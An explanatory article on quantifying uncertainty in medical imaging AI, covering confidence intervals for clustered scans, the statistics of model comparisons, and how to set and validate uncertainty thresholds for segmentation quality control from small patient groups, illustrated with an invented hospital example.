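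The advantage disappears when developers ask how often the model fails. Counting a Dice of 0.71 as a success and 0.69 as a failure reduces each outline to a single right or wrong answer again. In the running example, the same 24 patients give an interval 0.08 wide for the mean Dice and 0.24 wide for the share of acceptable outlines. An uncertainty threshold is meant to catch failures, so the wider interval is the relevant one for a system that accepts or flags predictions. The threshold has its own uncertainty, which comes from the separate patients used to set it.

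### Several scans from one patient

All these methods assume that the test cases are independent. Two scans of the same patient share anatomy, disease and often a scanner, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the other. The second scan adds less information than a scan of a new patient would.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in a score that comes from differences between patients. The design effect is the factor by which the similarity inflates the variance of the estimate:

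design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of scans per patient. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 65 scans from 10 patients and the ICC is 0.5. Then m is 6.5, the design effect is 1 + 5.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, and the effective sample size is 65 / 3.75, or about 17 independent scans. If the ICC were 0, the effective sample size would be 65. If it were 1, extra scans from the same patient would add no information, and the effective sample size would be 10, the number of patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains this last case for surveys that sample patients from the same medical practice.

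If 60 of the 65 outlines are acceptable, the Wilson interval is 0.83 to 0.97 when the outlines are treated as independent, and 0.71 to 0.98 with an effective sample size of 17.3. Anglin recommends also correcting for the small number of patients. This correction multiplies the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of patients. With 10 patients, t is 2.26, the effective size drops to 13, and the interval becomes 0.67 to 0.99.

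The simple formula assumes that every patient has about the same number of scans. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke study, uses a version for groups of unequal size: 1 + ((cv² + 1) × m − 1) × ICC, where cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. If a few patients had many more of the 65 scans than the others, giving a cv of 0.8, the design effect would rise to 5.8 and the effective size would fall to about 11.

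Developers can estimate the ICC from their own test results. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) gives the formula for patients with different numbers of slides:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k₀ − 1) × W)

B is the mean square between patients, which reflects how much their averages differ, and W is the mean square within patients. k₀ is the average number of slides per patient, adjusted for unequal numbers. That paper applies the formula to the model's predictions, but for an interval around performance, the developers should apply it to the score they are reporting, such as each scan's Dice. An ICC from 10 patients is a rough estimate, so it makes sense to calculate the interval for several plausible ICCs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends treating the number of patients as the main sample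 size, because the ICC is rarely known. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per person, with an ICC of 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments.

For AUROC and mean Dice, the solution is to resample patients instead of scans. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) used 2,000 bootstrap samples of patients, keeping all of each patient's images. It avoided DeLong's method, a standard formula for the interval around an AUROC, because that method treats images as independent and would understate the uncertainty. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) also resampled patients with all their images to compare patient groups.

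Resampling groups of related images instead of single images can change a conclusion. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) describes models that outline polyps in colonoscopy images with the help of a text caption. The researchers estimated that 39.7% of the caption's benefit remained when the caption came from a different image. Treating the 681 test images as independent gave an interval of 27.3% to 50.8%. Resampling the 273 video sequences gave 4.9% to 58.6%, and with the coarsest grouping of the images the interval included zero. The interval from resampling sequences is 2.3 times as wide as the first, which is more than the simple design effect allows for groups averaging 2.5 images. Some sequences probably contributed far more images than others, and the design effect formula is only approximate for a ratio like this one.

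Ignoring the grouping of images by patient does the most harm when each patient contributes many images. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each. Even with an ICC of only about 0.11, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 65% of the time. Developers should add patients rather than more scans per patient. With an ICC of 0.1 and 400 cases, Anglin's interval was ±0.043 with 10 cases per person and ±0.093 with 50.

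### Claims that one model beats another

Researchers often use performance estimates to argue that their new model is better than existing ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical image computing conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median improvement was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice. The median test set had 500 images in classification and 62 in segmentation.

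The researchers then estimated the probability that each claim was false, meaning that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the top-ranked one. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the top-ranked method scored higher in the test. It depends on the size of the difference, the size of the test set, and how similarly the two models behave. Two models that fail on the same patients are easier to compare, because hard cases lower both scores equally.

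For segmentation, they divide the difference in mean Dice by its standard error:

t = √n × (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

The two s values are the standard deviations of the models' Dice scores, and r is the correlation between those scores. The probability of a false claim is the chance that a value from Student's t distribution exceeds this t. Suppose the invented hospital tests a second model on the same 24 patients and gets a mean Dice of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the first. Both standard deviations are 0.10, and r is 0.67, the median that Christodoulou and colleagues measured on a separate collection of segmentation results. Then t is 0.60, and there is about a 28% chance that the second model is no better. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 180 patients.

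The calculation was possible for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. To support an improvement of 0.01, the test sets would have to be at least 8 times the median size in classification and 10 times in segmentation.

Few papers report how similarly the models behave, and many omit the standard deviation, so the researchers assumed typical values. Their conclusions held when they tried higher and lower values. The percentages for individual papers are less certain than the overall pattern. The formulas also treat every image as independent, so the real probability of a false claim was probably higher where a test set contained several images per patient.

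### Uncertainty from the training patients

A conventional interval treats the model as fixed and asks how its score would change with other test patients. The model itself would also have been different with other training patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose reporting both sources of uncertainty and the share that each contributes. They write Q for the performance estimate, θ for the model's parameters and d for the test sample, and split the total variance in two:

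Var(Q) = Var_θ(E_d(Q | θ)) + E_θ(Var_d(Q | θ))

The term before the plus sign is the model variance, σ_M², which measures how much the average score would vary between models trained on different samples. The term after it is the validation variance, σ_V², which comes from the finite test sample. M² is the model variance's share of the total, σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_V²), and V² is the rest.

To calculate σ_M² and σ_V², researchers draw several thousand plausible versions of the model and score each on the same test patients. The variance of those scores estimates σ_M². They also calculate the usual sampling variance of each version's score, and the average of those variances estimates σ_V².

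Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack from six patient characteristics. They developed it on 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died, and tested it on 1,717 patients from another region, 95 of whom died. The AUROC was 0.780, with a model standard deviation of 0.0190 and a validation standard deviation of 0.0252, so M² was 0.0190² / (0.0190² + 0.0252²), or 36%. The conventional interval ran from 0.732 to 0.828, and the interval that included both sources of uncertainty ran from 0.718 to 0.842.

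This share, M², varied widely with the performance measure. It was 12% for the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and 78% for the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The conventional interval for the slope was 0.91 to 1.34, and the combined interval was 0.67 to 1.58. A hospital that wants to tell patients their individual risk would therefore gain more from developing the model on more patients, while one interested mainly in the Brier score would gain more from testing it on more patients.

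When the researchers varied the numbers of training and test patients between 680 and 20,415, the total uncertainty in the Brier score and AUROC depended much more on the number of test patients. The uncertainty in the calibration measures depended on both numbers.

The interval to report depends on the decision. A hospital that will install one frozen network needs to know how that network performs, so the conventional interval is the right one. The combined interval is more useful to a group that expects to retrain the model or is deciding how to use the data from its next hundred patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that committees recommending a model should also consider the combined interval, since popular models are often updated.

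The method is harder to apply to deep learning. The heart attack model has a handful of coefficients with a known uncertainty, so a computer can draw 5,000 versions of the model almost at once. A neural network has no such summary of its uncertainty, so the invented hospital would have to retrain it on perhaps 200 bootstrap samples of its 72 training patients and score every version on the same 24 test patients. Retraining with only a different random seed each time would miss the variation due to which patients were in the training set.

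### Pretrained models and the size of the test set

Developers with few patients often start from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of other images to turn an image into a list of numbers. They leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Lotfinia and colleagues, for instance, fitted simple logistic regressions to the output of 13 public encoders. This approach leaves far fewer values to learn, so developers may need far fewer labelled patients for training.

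In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' terms, pretraining can reduce the model variance, but the validation variance still depends on the number of test patients. If a pretrained model produces 22 acceptable outlines in 24 patients, its Wilson interval is 0.74 to 0.98, the same as for a model trained from scratch with that result. A better model gets a slightly narrower interval, because proportions near 1 vary less. By Anglin's figures, measuring a proportion to within ±0.05 takes 93 patients if the true value is 0.95 and 145 if it is 0.90.

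Pretraining can narrow the interval indirectly by reducing the number of patients needed for training, which leaves more for testing. If the invented hospital needed only 30 patients for training instead of 72, it could keep 24 for setting the threshold and test on 66. If 60 of the 66 outlines were acceptable, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.96.

The test patients must also be new to the encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, and found that it included 114,625 (91%) of their own 125,992 chest X-ray test images. The pretraining had not used the labels, but these images were still not new to the encoder. A hospital's private scans are unlikely to be on such a list, but developers who test on a public dataset should check whether its images were used in pretraining.

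## Setting an uncertainty threshold from a group of patients

The developers at the invented hospital have reserved 24 patients for setting the uncertainty threshold. They need an uncertainty score for each patient's outline, then a rule for turning those scores into a threshold.

### Where uncertainty scores come from

Most methods, like Monte Carlo dropout, repeat a prediction with something changed and measure how much the answers differ. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same patients from different random starting weights. Test-time augmentation gives one network altered copies of the scan, such as rotated or mirrored ones.

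Repeated predictions take extra computing time. In *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) needed about six times the computation of a single network for their ensemble and ten times for dropout. Mean variance estimation, in which the network has a second output trained to predict the size of its own error, added almost no time.

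The software then summarises the variation in one number. The most common choice is predictive entropy:

H = −Σ p̄_c × log p̄_c

Here p̄_c is the probability of class c, averaged over all runs, and the sum covers all classes. The entropy H is the same whether every run gives 50% or half the runs give 0% and half give 100%, because the average is 50% in both cases. Mutual information separates the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs from H. It is zero in the first case and at its maximum in the second.

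*An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on four models that predict patients' outcomes after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. With dropout and ensembles, more certain predictions were generally more accurate. For swallowing problems, accuracy rose from 0.8 to over 0.9 after the researchers set aside the most uncertain half of the 241 validation patients. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results, probably because random changes to a dose map don't produce a realistic patient. Mutual information was erratic because in yes/no predictions it is a small difference between two entropies.

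### One score per patient

A segmentation network produces an uncertainty value for every pixel (or voxel, in a 3D scan), but staff accept or flag whole outlines, so each outline needs a single score. The simplest score is the mean over all pixels, but it is biased by organ size. Uncertainty is concentrated at an organ's edge, and a large organ has a longer edge, so its mean is higher even when the outline is good.

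Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested alternatives to the mean pixel score on six public collections of scans. The mean was usually among the worst methods. Ignoring pixels near the edge, or using only the least certain small block of the image, helped a little. Training a second model to predict the Dice from the pixel scores helped on most collections but failed badly on the prostate scans, which had only 26 training cases.

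The most reliable score was the pairwise Dice. With an ensemble of five networks, the software compares every pair of outlines and averages the ten Dice scores. A high average means that the outlines are similar, but they can all be wrong. In one kidney scan, all the networks outlined the same wrong region, and no threshold on pairwise Dice would have caught it. Pairwise Dice also isn't an estimate of the true Dice, and the two differed substantially in one scan of a COVID-19 patient. A hospital that requires a true Dice of 0.7 therefore can't use 0.7 as its cut-off for pairwise Dice. It has to set the cut-off by checking which scores went with failures in past patients.

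*Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) derives a score from the entropy map by simulating a Dice. If a pixel's entropy is H, on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel inside the outline counts as 1 − H correct and H wrongly included. A pixel outside counts as H wrongly left out. The score is

2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)

Suppose an outline covers 100 pixels, 80 with zero entropy and 20 with an entropy of 0.5, and 20 pixels just outside it also have an entropy of 0.5. The score is 2 × 90 / (180 + 10 + 10) = 0.9. Because the formula accounts for the outline's size, the score should be less biased by size than the mean.

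### Rules for choosing the threshold

Suppose the invented hospital ranks its 24 threshold-setting patients by the model's uncertainty, from lowest to highest. An expert has drawn a reference outline for each patient, and the model's outlines failed for those ranked 11, 17 and 22. Different rules give very different thresholds for these patients.

The simplest rule sets the threshold without considering which outlines failed. The developers decide what share of patients staff can review, say 10%, and use the matching percentile of past scores, here the 90th. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a version that suits small groups, in which the threshold is the k-th smallest of n past scores and k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. In that paper, the scores come from labelled images and α limits errors. With plain uncertainty scores, α limits only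 the share of patients flagged. For 24 patients and α = 10%, k is 23, and staff would flag 2 in 25 future patients on average. The rule needs no labels, so a hospital can apply it to every scan in its archive, and it makes the workload predictable. But in the example staff would accept 23 of the 24 outlines, including all three failures.

Some groups instead set the cut-off at the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making for Clinical Assessment of Auto-Segmented Contour Quality* (Wang, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2025) describes a lung cancer project that used this rule for Dice scores. The rule resembles a percentile rule, but it flags the intended share only if the scores are normally distributed, and Dice scores often aren't.

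With labels, developers can look for the cut-off that best separates good outlines from failures. They often use Youden's index, which is the share of failures flagged plus the share of good outlines accepted, minus 1. In the example it is highest, at 0.48, when staff accept only the ten least uncertain outlines and flag the rest, which include all three failures and 11 of the 21 good outlines. The rule is convenient because nobody has to state a tolerable risk. However, it counts missing a share of the failures the same as reviewing an equal share of the good outlines. As Wang and colleagues point out, accepting a bad outline can harm a patient, while reviewing a good one only takes time.

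If clinicians can state a tolerable failure rate, developers can derive the threshold from it. Wang and colleagues did this for a model that rates outlines of the rectum, slice by slice. They fine-tuned the model on 30 labelled patients and used another 34 to set the threshold. They sorted the cases from those 34 patients by uncertainty, calculated the accuracy of all cases up to each point, and set the threshold where that accuracy was 90%. In the test set, 98.2% of slices fell below the threshold, and the model rated 93.6% of those correctly.

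The threshold contributed little to that result, because accuracy on all the test slices was already 92.9%. Clinicians had judged that 93.1% of the outlines needed minor revision at most, so a model that passed every outline would have done about as well. Labeling also took a lot of clinicians' time, with one clinician rating 4,614 slices for development and three clinicians each rating all 1,922 test slices.

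Schneider and colleagues' study is a more informative test of the same rule. Their networks calculate the radiation dose from each segment of a treatment plan. The team chose thresholds that gave a 10% failure rate among accepted segments, then applied them unchanged to other patients from the same hospital. In those patients, the failure rate among accepted segments was 7.2% for dropout, 7.5% for mean variance estimation and 9.1% for the ensemble. The ensemble accepted 77% of segments and flagged 49% of the failures, while dropout accepted 45% and flagged 77%. By the reported figures, about 14% of all segments failed, so a threshold could meet the 10% target and still miss many failures.

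With 24 patients, the accuracy curve is jagged. In the invented example, accuracy among accepted outlines falls below 90% at the 17th patient and rises back above it by the 21st. Staff accept 16 outlines with one failure or 21 with two, depending on which crossing the developers use. The developers should decide which crossing to use before they see the curve.

Two further methods include a safety margin for small groups. Conformal risk control limits the share of all patients whose outline is both accepted and a failure. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the correction: with n patients and a limit of α, the observed share must not exceed

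α* = (n + 1)/n × α − 1/n

With an uncorrected limit of 5%, staff could accept the first 16 outlines, which include one failure, or 4.2% of the 24 patients. The corrected limit is 1.0%, which allows no accepted failures, so staff could accept only the first ten outlines. The developers would need at least 39 patients before the corrected limit allowed one accepted failure. The guarantee holds on average over many threshold-setting groups, and only if future patients are like past ones, which they may not be at another hospital.

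*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an algorithm that bounds the failure rate among accepted cases with a stated confidence. It tries a short series of cut-offs and calculates the highest true failure rate compatible with the observed failures at each one. Because it tries several, it divides the permitted chance of error among them. With 24 patients it tries five cut-offs, so 95% confidence overall requires 99% at each. At that level, the highest compatible failure rate is above 30% for every cut-off in the example.

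| Rule, applied to the same 24 patients | Reference outlines needed | Outlines accepted | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, 10% flagged | No | 23 | 3 |
| Best separation (Youden's index) | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| At most 10% failures among accepted | Yes | 16 or 21 | 1 or 2 |
| Accepted failures at most 5% of all patients | Yes | 16 | 1 |
| The same, with the small-sample correction | Yes | 10 | 0 |
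| 95% confidence of at most 10% failures among accepted | Yes | No cut-off qualifies | – |

### A complete procedure for segmentation

*Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, which Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero presented in April 2026 at the neural networks conference ESANN, describes an algorithm that combines a stated risk with an estimate of the work saved. The cut-off applies to certainty instead of uncertainty, so staff accept outlines at or above it. In the paper's experiments, certainty is the average Dice between the final outline and the outlines from the individual runs.

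1. Clinicians choose a quality standard Q, such as a Dice of 0.7, and a risk tolerance R, such as 5%.
2. Developers record the certainty and the true Dice for each of N patients.
3. The certainty of each failure (Dice below Q) becomes a candidate cut-off.
4. For each candidate, the software calculates two shares of all N patients. The automation gain is the share with accepted outlines that meet Q, and the risk is the share with accepted outlines that don't.
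5. The software chooses C*, the candidate with the highest risk that does not exceed R.
6. The software draws bootstrap samples of N patients and recalculates the gain at C* in each. The 5th percentile of these gains is the lower bound on the gain. The software calculates a lower bound on the mean Dice of the accepted outlines that meet Q in the same way.

In the invented example, a tolerance of 5% allows one accepted failure, so the listed steps set C* at the certainty of the 11th patient. Staff accept 11 outlines, ten of them good, for a gain of 10/24, or 42%. Rimez and colleagues also define C* as the cut-off with the highest gain within the tolerance, which would be looser. Staff could then accept five more good outlines before the second failure, for a gain of 63%. The listed steps are safer. By the reasoning behind conformal risk control, the true risk at the cut-off they give would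 average 1/25, or 4%, over many groups of 24 patients. At the looser cut-off, it could average nearly 8%.

Rimez and colleagues tested the procedure on tumour outlines in four public datasets, estimating uncertainty with dropout, ensembles, test-time augmentation and a method based on how well the network reconstructs its input. With Q = 0.7 and R = 3%, the lower bound on the gain was above 50% for brain MRI and much lower for the lung, abdominal and pancreas CT scans. For the pancreas, most systems had a lower bound no higher than the risk tolerance, and the researchers called them unsafe. Raising Q to 0.8 reduced the lower bound for brain scans to 40% or less. The ranking of the uncertainty methods also changed with Q and R, so a hospital should compare methods at the values it intends to use.

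The guarantee is weaker than its wording suggests, because the algorithm calculates risk as a share of all patients, including those whose outlines staff flag. In an example with abdominal scans, Q was 0.7, R was 5% and the lower bound on the gain was 27%. Rimez and colleagues conclude that "less than 5% of automated segmentations" will have a Dice below 0.7. But with a gain of 27%, staff would accept 27 good outlines and up to five failures per 100 patients, so the failure rate among accepted outlines could be 5/32, or about 16%. The rate is lower if the true gain is above its lower bound, but with a 5% risk it would fall to 5% only if the gain were 95%.

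Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish selective risk, the failure rate among accepted cases, from generalized risk, the share of all cases that are accepted failures. They recommend generalized risk for comparing methods across many thresholds, and selective risk for describing a system with a fixed threshold. A department can use generalized risk to estimate how many bad outlines will be accepted each month, but a clinician looking at an accepted outline needs selective risk. The distinction also affects the test for unsafe systems, because half of the accepted outlines are failures if the gain only equals the risk.

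The bootstrap leaves out part of the uncertainty because the software keeps C* fixed in every sample. With other patients, the developers would have chosen a different C*, and the gain would have changed too. Choosing C* again in each sample would capture some of this variation. The algorithm also uses the same patients to choose C* and to estimate the gain, and it puts no upper bound on the risk. In the invented example, one accepted failure among 24 patients has a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 20%, even with C* fixed.

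The reported mean Dice covers only accepted outlines that meet Q, so it is always at least 0.7. In the abdominal example it is 0.82. If the five accepted outlines that don't meet Q each had a Dice of 0.5, the mean over all 32 accepted outlines would be 0.77.

Developers can keep this procedure and still fix most of these problems. They can choose the cut-off based on the failure rate among accepted outlines, then leave it unchanged while they measure the failure rate and the gain on separate test patients, reporting an interval for each.

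### Pixel thresholds in a prostate study

In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026), van Lente, Pluim and colleagues set thresholds for individual pixels. Their patients had prostate cancer and received MRI-guided radiotherapy at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden. Staff there correct outlines of the treatment target, bladder and rectum while the patient lies in the treatment position, so highlighting the doubtful parts could save time. The researchers developed a network to draw these outlines using 151 scans from 26 patients, and tested it on 65 scans from another ten.

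The researchers ran the network 50 times with dropout. For each pixel and organ, they calculated one term of the entropy, −p × log p, where p is the average probability that the pixel belongs to that organ. At least 97% of correctly classified pixels had a value of 0.05 or below, while at least 70% of misclassified pixels had a value above 0.10, and many were near 0.35. The researchers used these distributions to choose thresholds from 0.30 to 0.36.

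They say only that the distributions came from "in-distribution data", meaning ordinary patient scans like those used in training, and mention no separate patients for setting thresholds. They probably used the test scans, in which case they used the same ten patients to suggest the thresholds and to evaluate them.

At a threshold of 0.36, the Dice among certain pixels was 0.87 for the target, 0.96 for the bladder and 0.88 for the rectum. Among uncertain pixels it was 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01. Much of this contrast follows from the formula, so it is weaker evidence of error detection than it appears. With natural logarithms, which the reported values suggest, −p × log p can't exceed 0.37, and it exceeds 0.36 only when p is between about 0.30 and 0.45. The network usually assigns such a pixel to something other than the organ, because another class is more probable. The uncertain group therefore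 contains almost no pixels that the network assigned to the organ, so its Dice must be close to zero.

By the same arithmetic, this threshold misses most pixels that the network wrongly included in an organ, since their probability is usually above 0.5. Excluding the uncertain pixels raised the Dice by only about one percentage point over the network's overall results. Entropy summed over all classes would avoid this problem, and a lower threshold would also help. At 0.10, the system would flag at least 70% of the wrong pixels and at most 3% of the correct ones, although correct pixels are so numerous that 3% of them could still outnumber the errors.

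Van Lente and colleagues also tested whether a score for the whole scan could be used to detect that staff had used the wrong kind of scan. They applied the network to scans of ten healthy volunteers, taken with a different MRI sequence, and the Dice for the target dropped from 0.86 to 0.65. The mean mutual information separated all ten volunteers' scans from the patients' scans, but with so few volunteers, the Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 72% to 100%. The volunteers also differed from the patients in anatomy, and the patients had fuller bladders because they followed a drinking schedule, so the MRI sequence may not account for the whole difference.

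### Thresholds for each image

One cut-off works equally well for everyone only if a given score means the same chance of failure in every patient. Developers can relax this assumption by setting a threshold for each group, as Yan and colleagues did for each organ. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) sets thresholds for groups that the software derives from the prediction, so it can assign a new case to a group without a reference outline. However, each group needs enough labelled cases, and 24 patients with three failures are too few to divide well.

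In *Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*, Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues adjust the quality standard to each image instead. They reason that an outline is good enough if it agrees with an expert's about as well as other experts' outlines do. Three radiologists outlined COVID-19 damage on 7,740 CT slices, and one of them repeated the work two weeks later. The mean Dice score between their outlines was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Agreement was lowest where the damage had a fragmented texture or a complicated shape.

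The researchers trained a model to predict this agreement for each slice, using the scan, the automatic outline and an uncertainty map. Its mean error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 when they used 0.68 for every slice. For one patient the model predicted 0.82, and the experts' actual agreement was 0.85. For another it predicted 0.60, and the actual agreement was 0.56. A fixed standard of 0.68 would have been too lenient for the first patient and too strict for the second.

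They then simulated the effect on quality control. The image-specific standard accepted 87.7% of good slices and rejected 87.3% of bad ones, compared with 76.2% and 73.8% for the fixed standard. But they drew the Dice scores at random, without regard to how hard each slice was. A real network probably does worse on hard slices, so the actual benefit could be quite different.

The method also needs several expert outlines of each training image, which few small hospitals have. It only sets the standard that a model's outline should meet. In routine use nobody knows the outline's true Dice, so the hospital still has to estimate it from an uncertainty score and check on past patients how reliable that estimate is.

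## How far the threshold moves when the group is small

A threshold computed from 24 patients is an estimate, and another 24 patients from the same hospital would have given a different one. In the running example, the model's outlines failed for the patients ranked 11, 17 and 22 from lowest to highest uncertainty. If the developers set the threshold just below the first of these failures, staff accept 10 of the 24 outlines (42%). If the patient ranked 11 had gone to another hospital, the same rule would have put the threshold just below the next failure, and staff would have accepted 15 of 23 (65%).

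### The flag rate behind a percentile threshold

The percentile rule is the easiest to analyse because it doesn't use failures. To flag at most 10% of patients, it sets the threshold at the 23rd-lowest of the 24 scores. The true flag rate is the share of all future patients who will score above that threshold. Its distribution can be derived in four steps.

1. Give each of the 24 patients a number, the share of all future patients who would score higher. Nobody can observe these shares, but a random patient has a 10% chance of belonging to the highest-scoring 10%, a 50% chance of belonging to the highest-scoring half, and so on. A random patient's share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
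2. The threshold is the second-highest score, so the true flag rate is the second-smallest of the 24 shares.
3. The second-smallest share is above some value x only if at most one of the 24 shares is below x. The chance of this is (1 − x)²⁴ + 24x(1 − x)²³, where the first term is the chance that no share is below x.
4. For x = 0.10, the two terms are 0.080 and 0.213, which add up to 0.29.

The developers wanted staff to review at most 10% of patients, but there is a 29% chance that staff will review more. The formula in step 3 describes the Beta(2, 23) distribution. More generally, if the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the flag rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. Its mean here is 2/25, or 8%, because 24 random points divide the range from 0 to 1 into 25 gaps of equal average length, and two of those gaps lie above the threshold. The middle 95% of the distribution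 runs from 1% to 21%. A department with 100 scans a month would expect 8 reviews, but its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21.

The final test is too small to reveal a badly placed threshold. Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that chance affects the result through both the patients used to set the threshold and the patients used to test it. With both included, staff would flag none of the invented hospital's 24 test patients about 24% of the time, and five or more about 9% of the time.

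Larger groups give a more predictable flag rate:

| Patients setting the threshold | Mean flag rate | 97.5th percentile | Chance that the flag rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.0% | 21% | 29% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 19% | 43% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 16% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 12% | 48% |

As the group grows, the mean flag rate moves closer to 10%, so the chance of exceeding 10% rises, but the likely excess shrinks. With 1,000 patients, the flag rate will rarely be above 12%.

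Because the percentile rule needs no labels, the invented hospital could use 1,000 scans from its archive, leaving out the patients used for training.

### Too few failures to place a cut

A predictable flag rate tells staff how much work to expect, but not how many failures they will catch. To measure that, the developers need labelled failures, and a small group has very few. If 8% of outlines fail, a group of 24 patients will have about two failures on average. It has a 14% chance of having none, in which case there are no failures to set the threshold by, and a 28% chance of having exactly one.

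Suppose the developers set the threshold just below the least uncertain failure, so that staff would have flagged every failure in the group. The reasoning about ordered scores applies again, with failures in place of patients. With f failures, staff will wrongly accept an average of 1/(f + 1) of future failures, which is a third with two failures and a quarter with the three in the running example. The one-sided 95% upper limit on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/f), which is 78% with two failures and 63% with three, so a threshold that caught every failure in the group could still miss most later ones.

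To be 95% confident of missing at most 10% of failures, the developers would need 29 failures, all of them above the threshold. At a failure rate of 8%, they would have to label scans from about 360 patients to find that many. The number of failures matters much more than the number of patients, so a hospital with a limited labelling budget gains most by labelling scans where failures are likely, such as its most uncertain ones. It must record how it chose those scans, because their failure rate will be higher than in ordinary patients.

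### No failures among the accepted outlines

Small studies often report that none of the accepted predictions was wrong. Suppose the developers freeze a threshold, and staff accept 18 of the 24 final test patients, all with good outlines. The observed failure rate is 0%, but 18 good outlines in a row are not unusual for a model that fails fairly often. If the true failure rate among accepted outlines is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

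p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 18, the limit is 15%, so the data are compatible with about one failure in every seven accepted outlines. The quick approximation 3/n gives 17%. Bringing the limit down to 5% takes 59 accepted outlines without a failure, and a single failure among the 59 would raise it to 7.8%. If staff accept the outlines for three quarters of patients, the hospital has to test about 79 patients to get 59 accepted outlines.

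The formula is valid only if the developers chose the threshold without looking at these patients. It does not apply to the ten outlines accepted in the threshold-setting group, because the developers put the threshold just below that group's first failure.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the best-known method for attaching a guarantee to a cut-off calculated from a small group. For a classifier, it returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It works in three steps.

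1. For each threshold-setting patient, the software calculates how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
2. It sorts the scores and picks the cut-off with the same formula as the percentile rule, except that α is now the permitted error rate.
3. For a new patient, it calculates the score of every possible label and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

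The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 1 − α of the time, a frequency called coverage. With 24 patients and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 23rd-lowest score. If a new patient comes from the same population, the score of their correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 25 places when it is ranked with the other 24. Only two of those places are above the cut-off, so the set misses the correct label 2 times in 25, or 8%. This argument works for any model and any group size, which is why the method appeals to researchers with few patients.

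That 8% is an average over both the new patient and the group used to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that the coverage of one fixed threshold is random and will be somewhat above or below the target. This coverage follows the same kind of Beta distribution as the flag rate.

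Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that average coverage is of little use to a hospital, because it describes a clinic that collects a new threshold-setting group before each round of predictions, whereas a real clinic sets the threshold once and uses it for many patients. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in small patches of colon images, using 10,000 patches from a public collection. They then computed thresholds from many groups of 10 to 200 other patches, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was above the target, as the theory requires, but 19% of the groups of 10 gave coverage below 85%. Coverage this low disappeared only when the groups reached 200 patches.

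These results follow almost entirely from arithmetic. With 10 cases, the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that coverage is below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. The calculated chance falls to 11% with 50 cases and 1.5% with 200, whatever the model or the disease. The cases in the experiment were image patches, though, and coverage is likely to vary more than this if a hospital collects 200 patches from only 20 patients.

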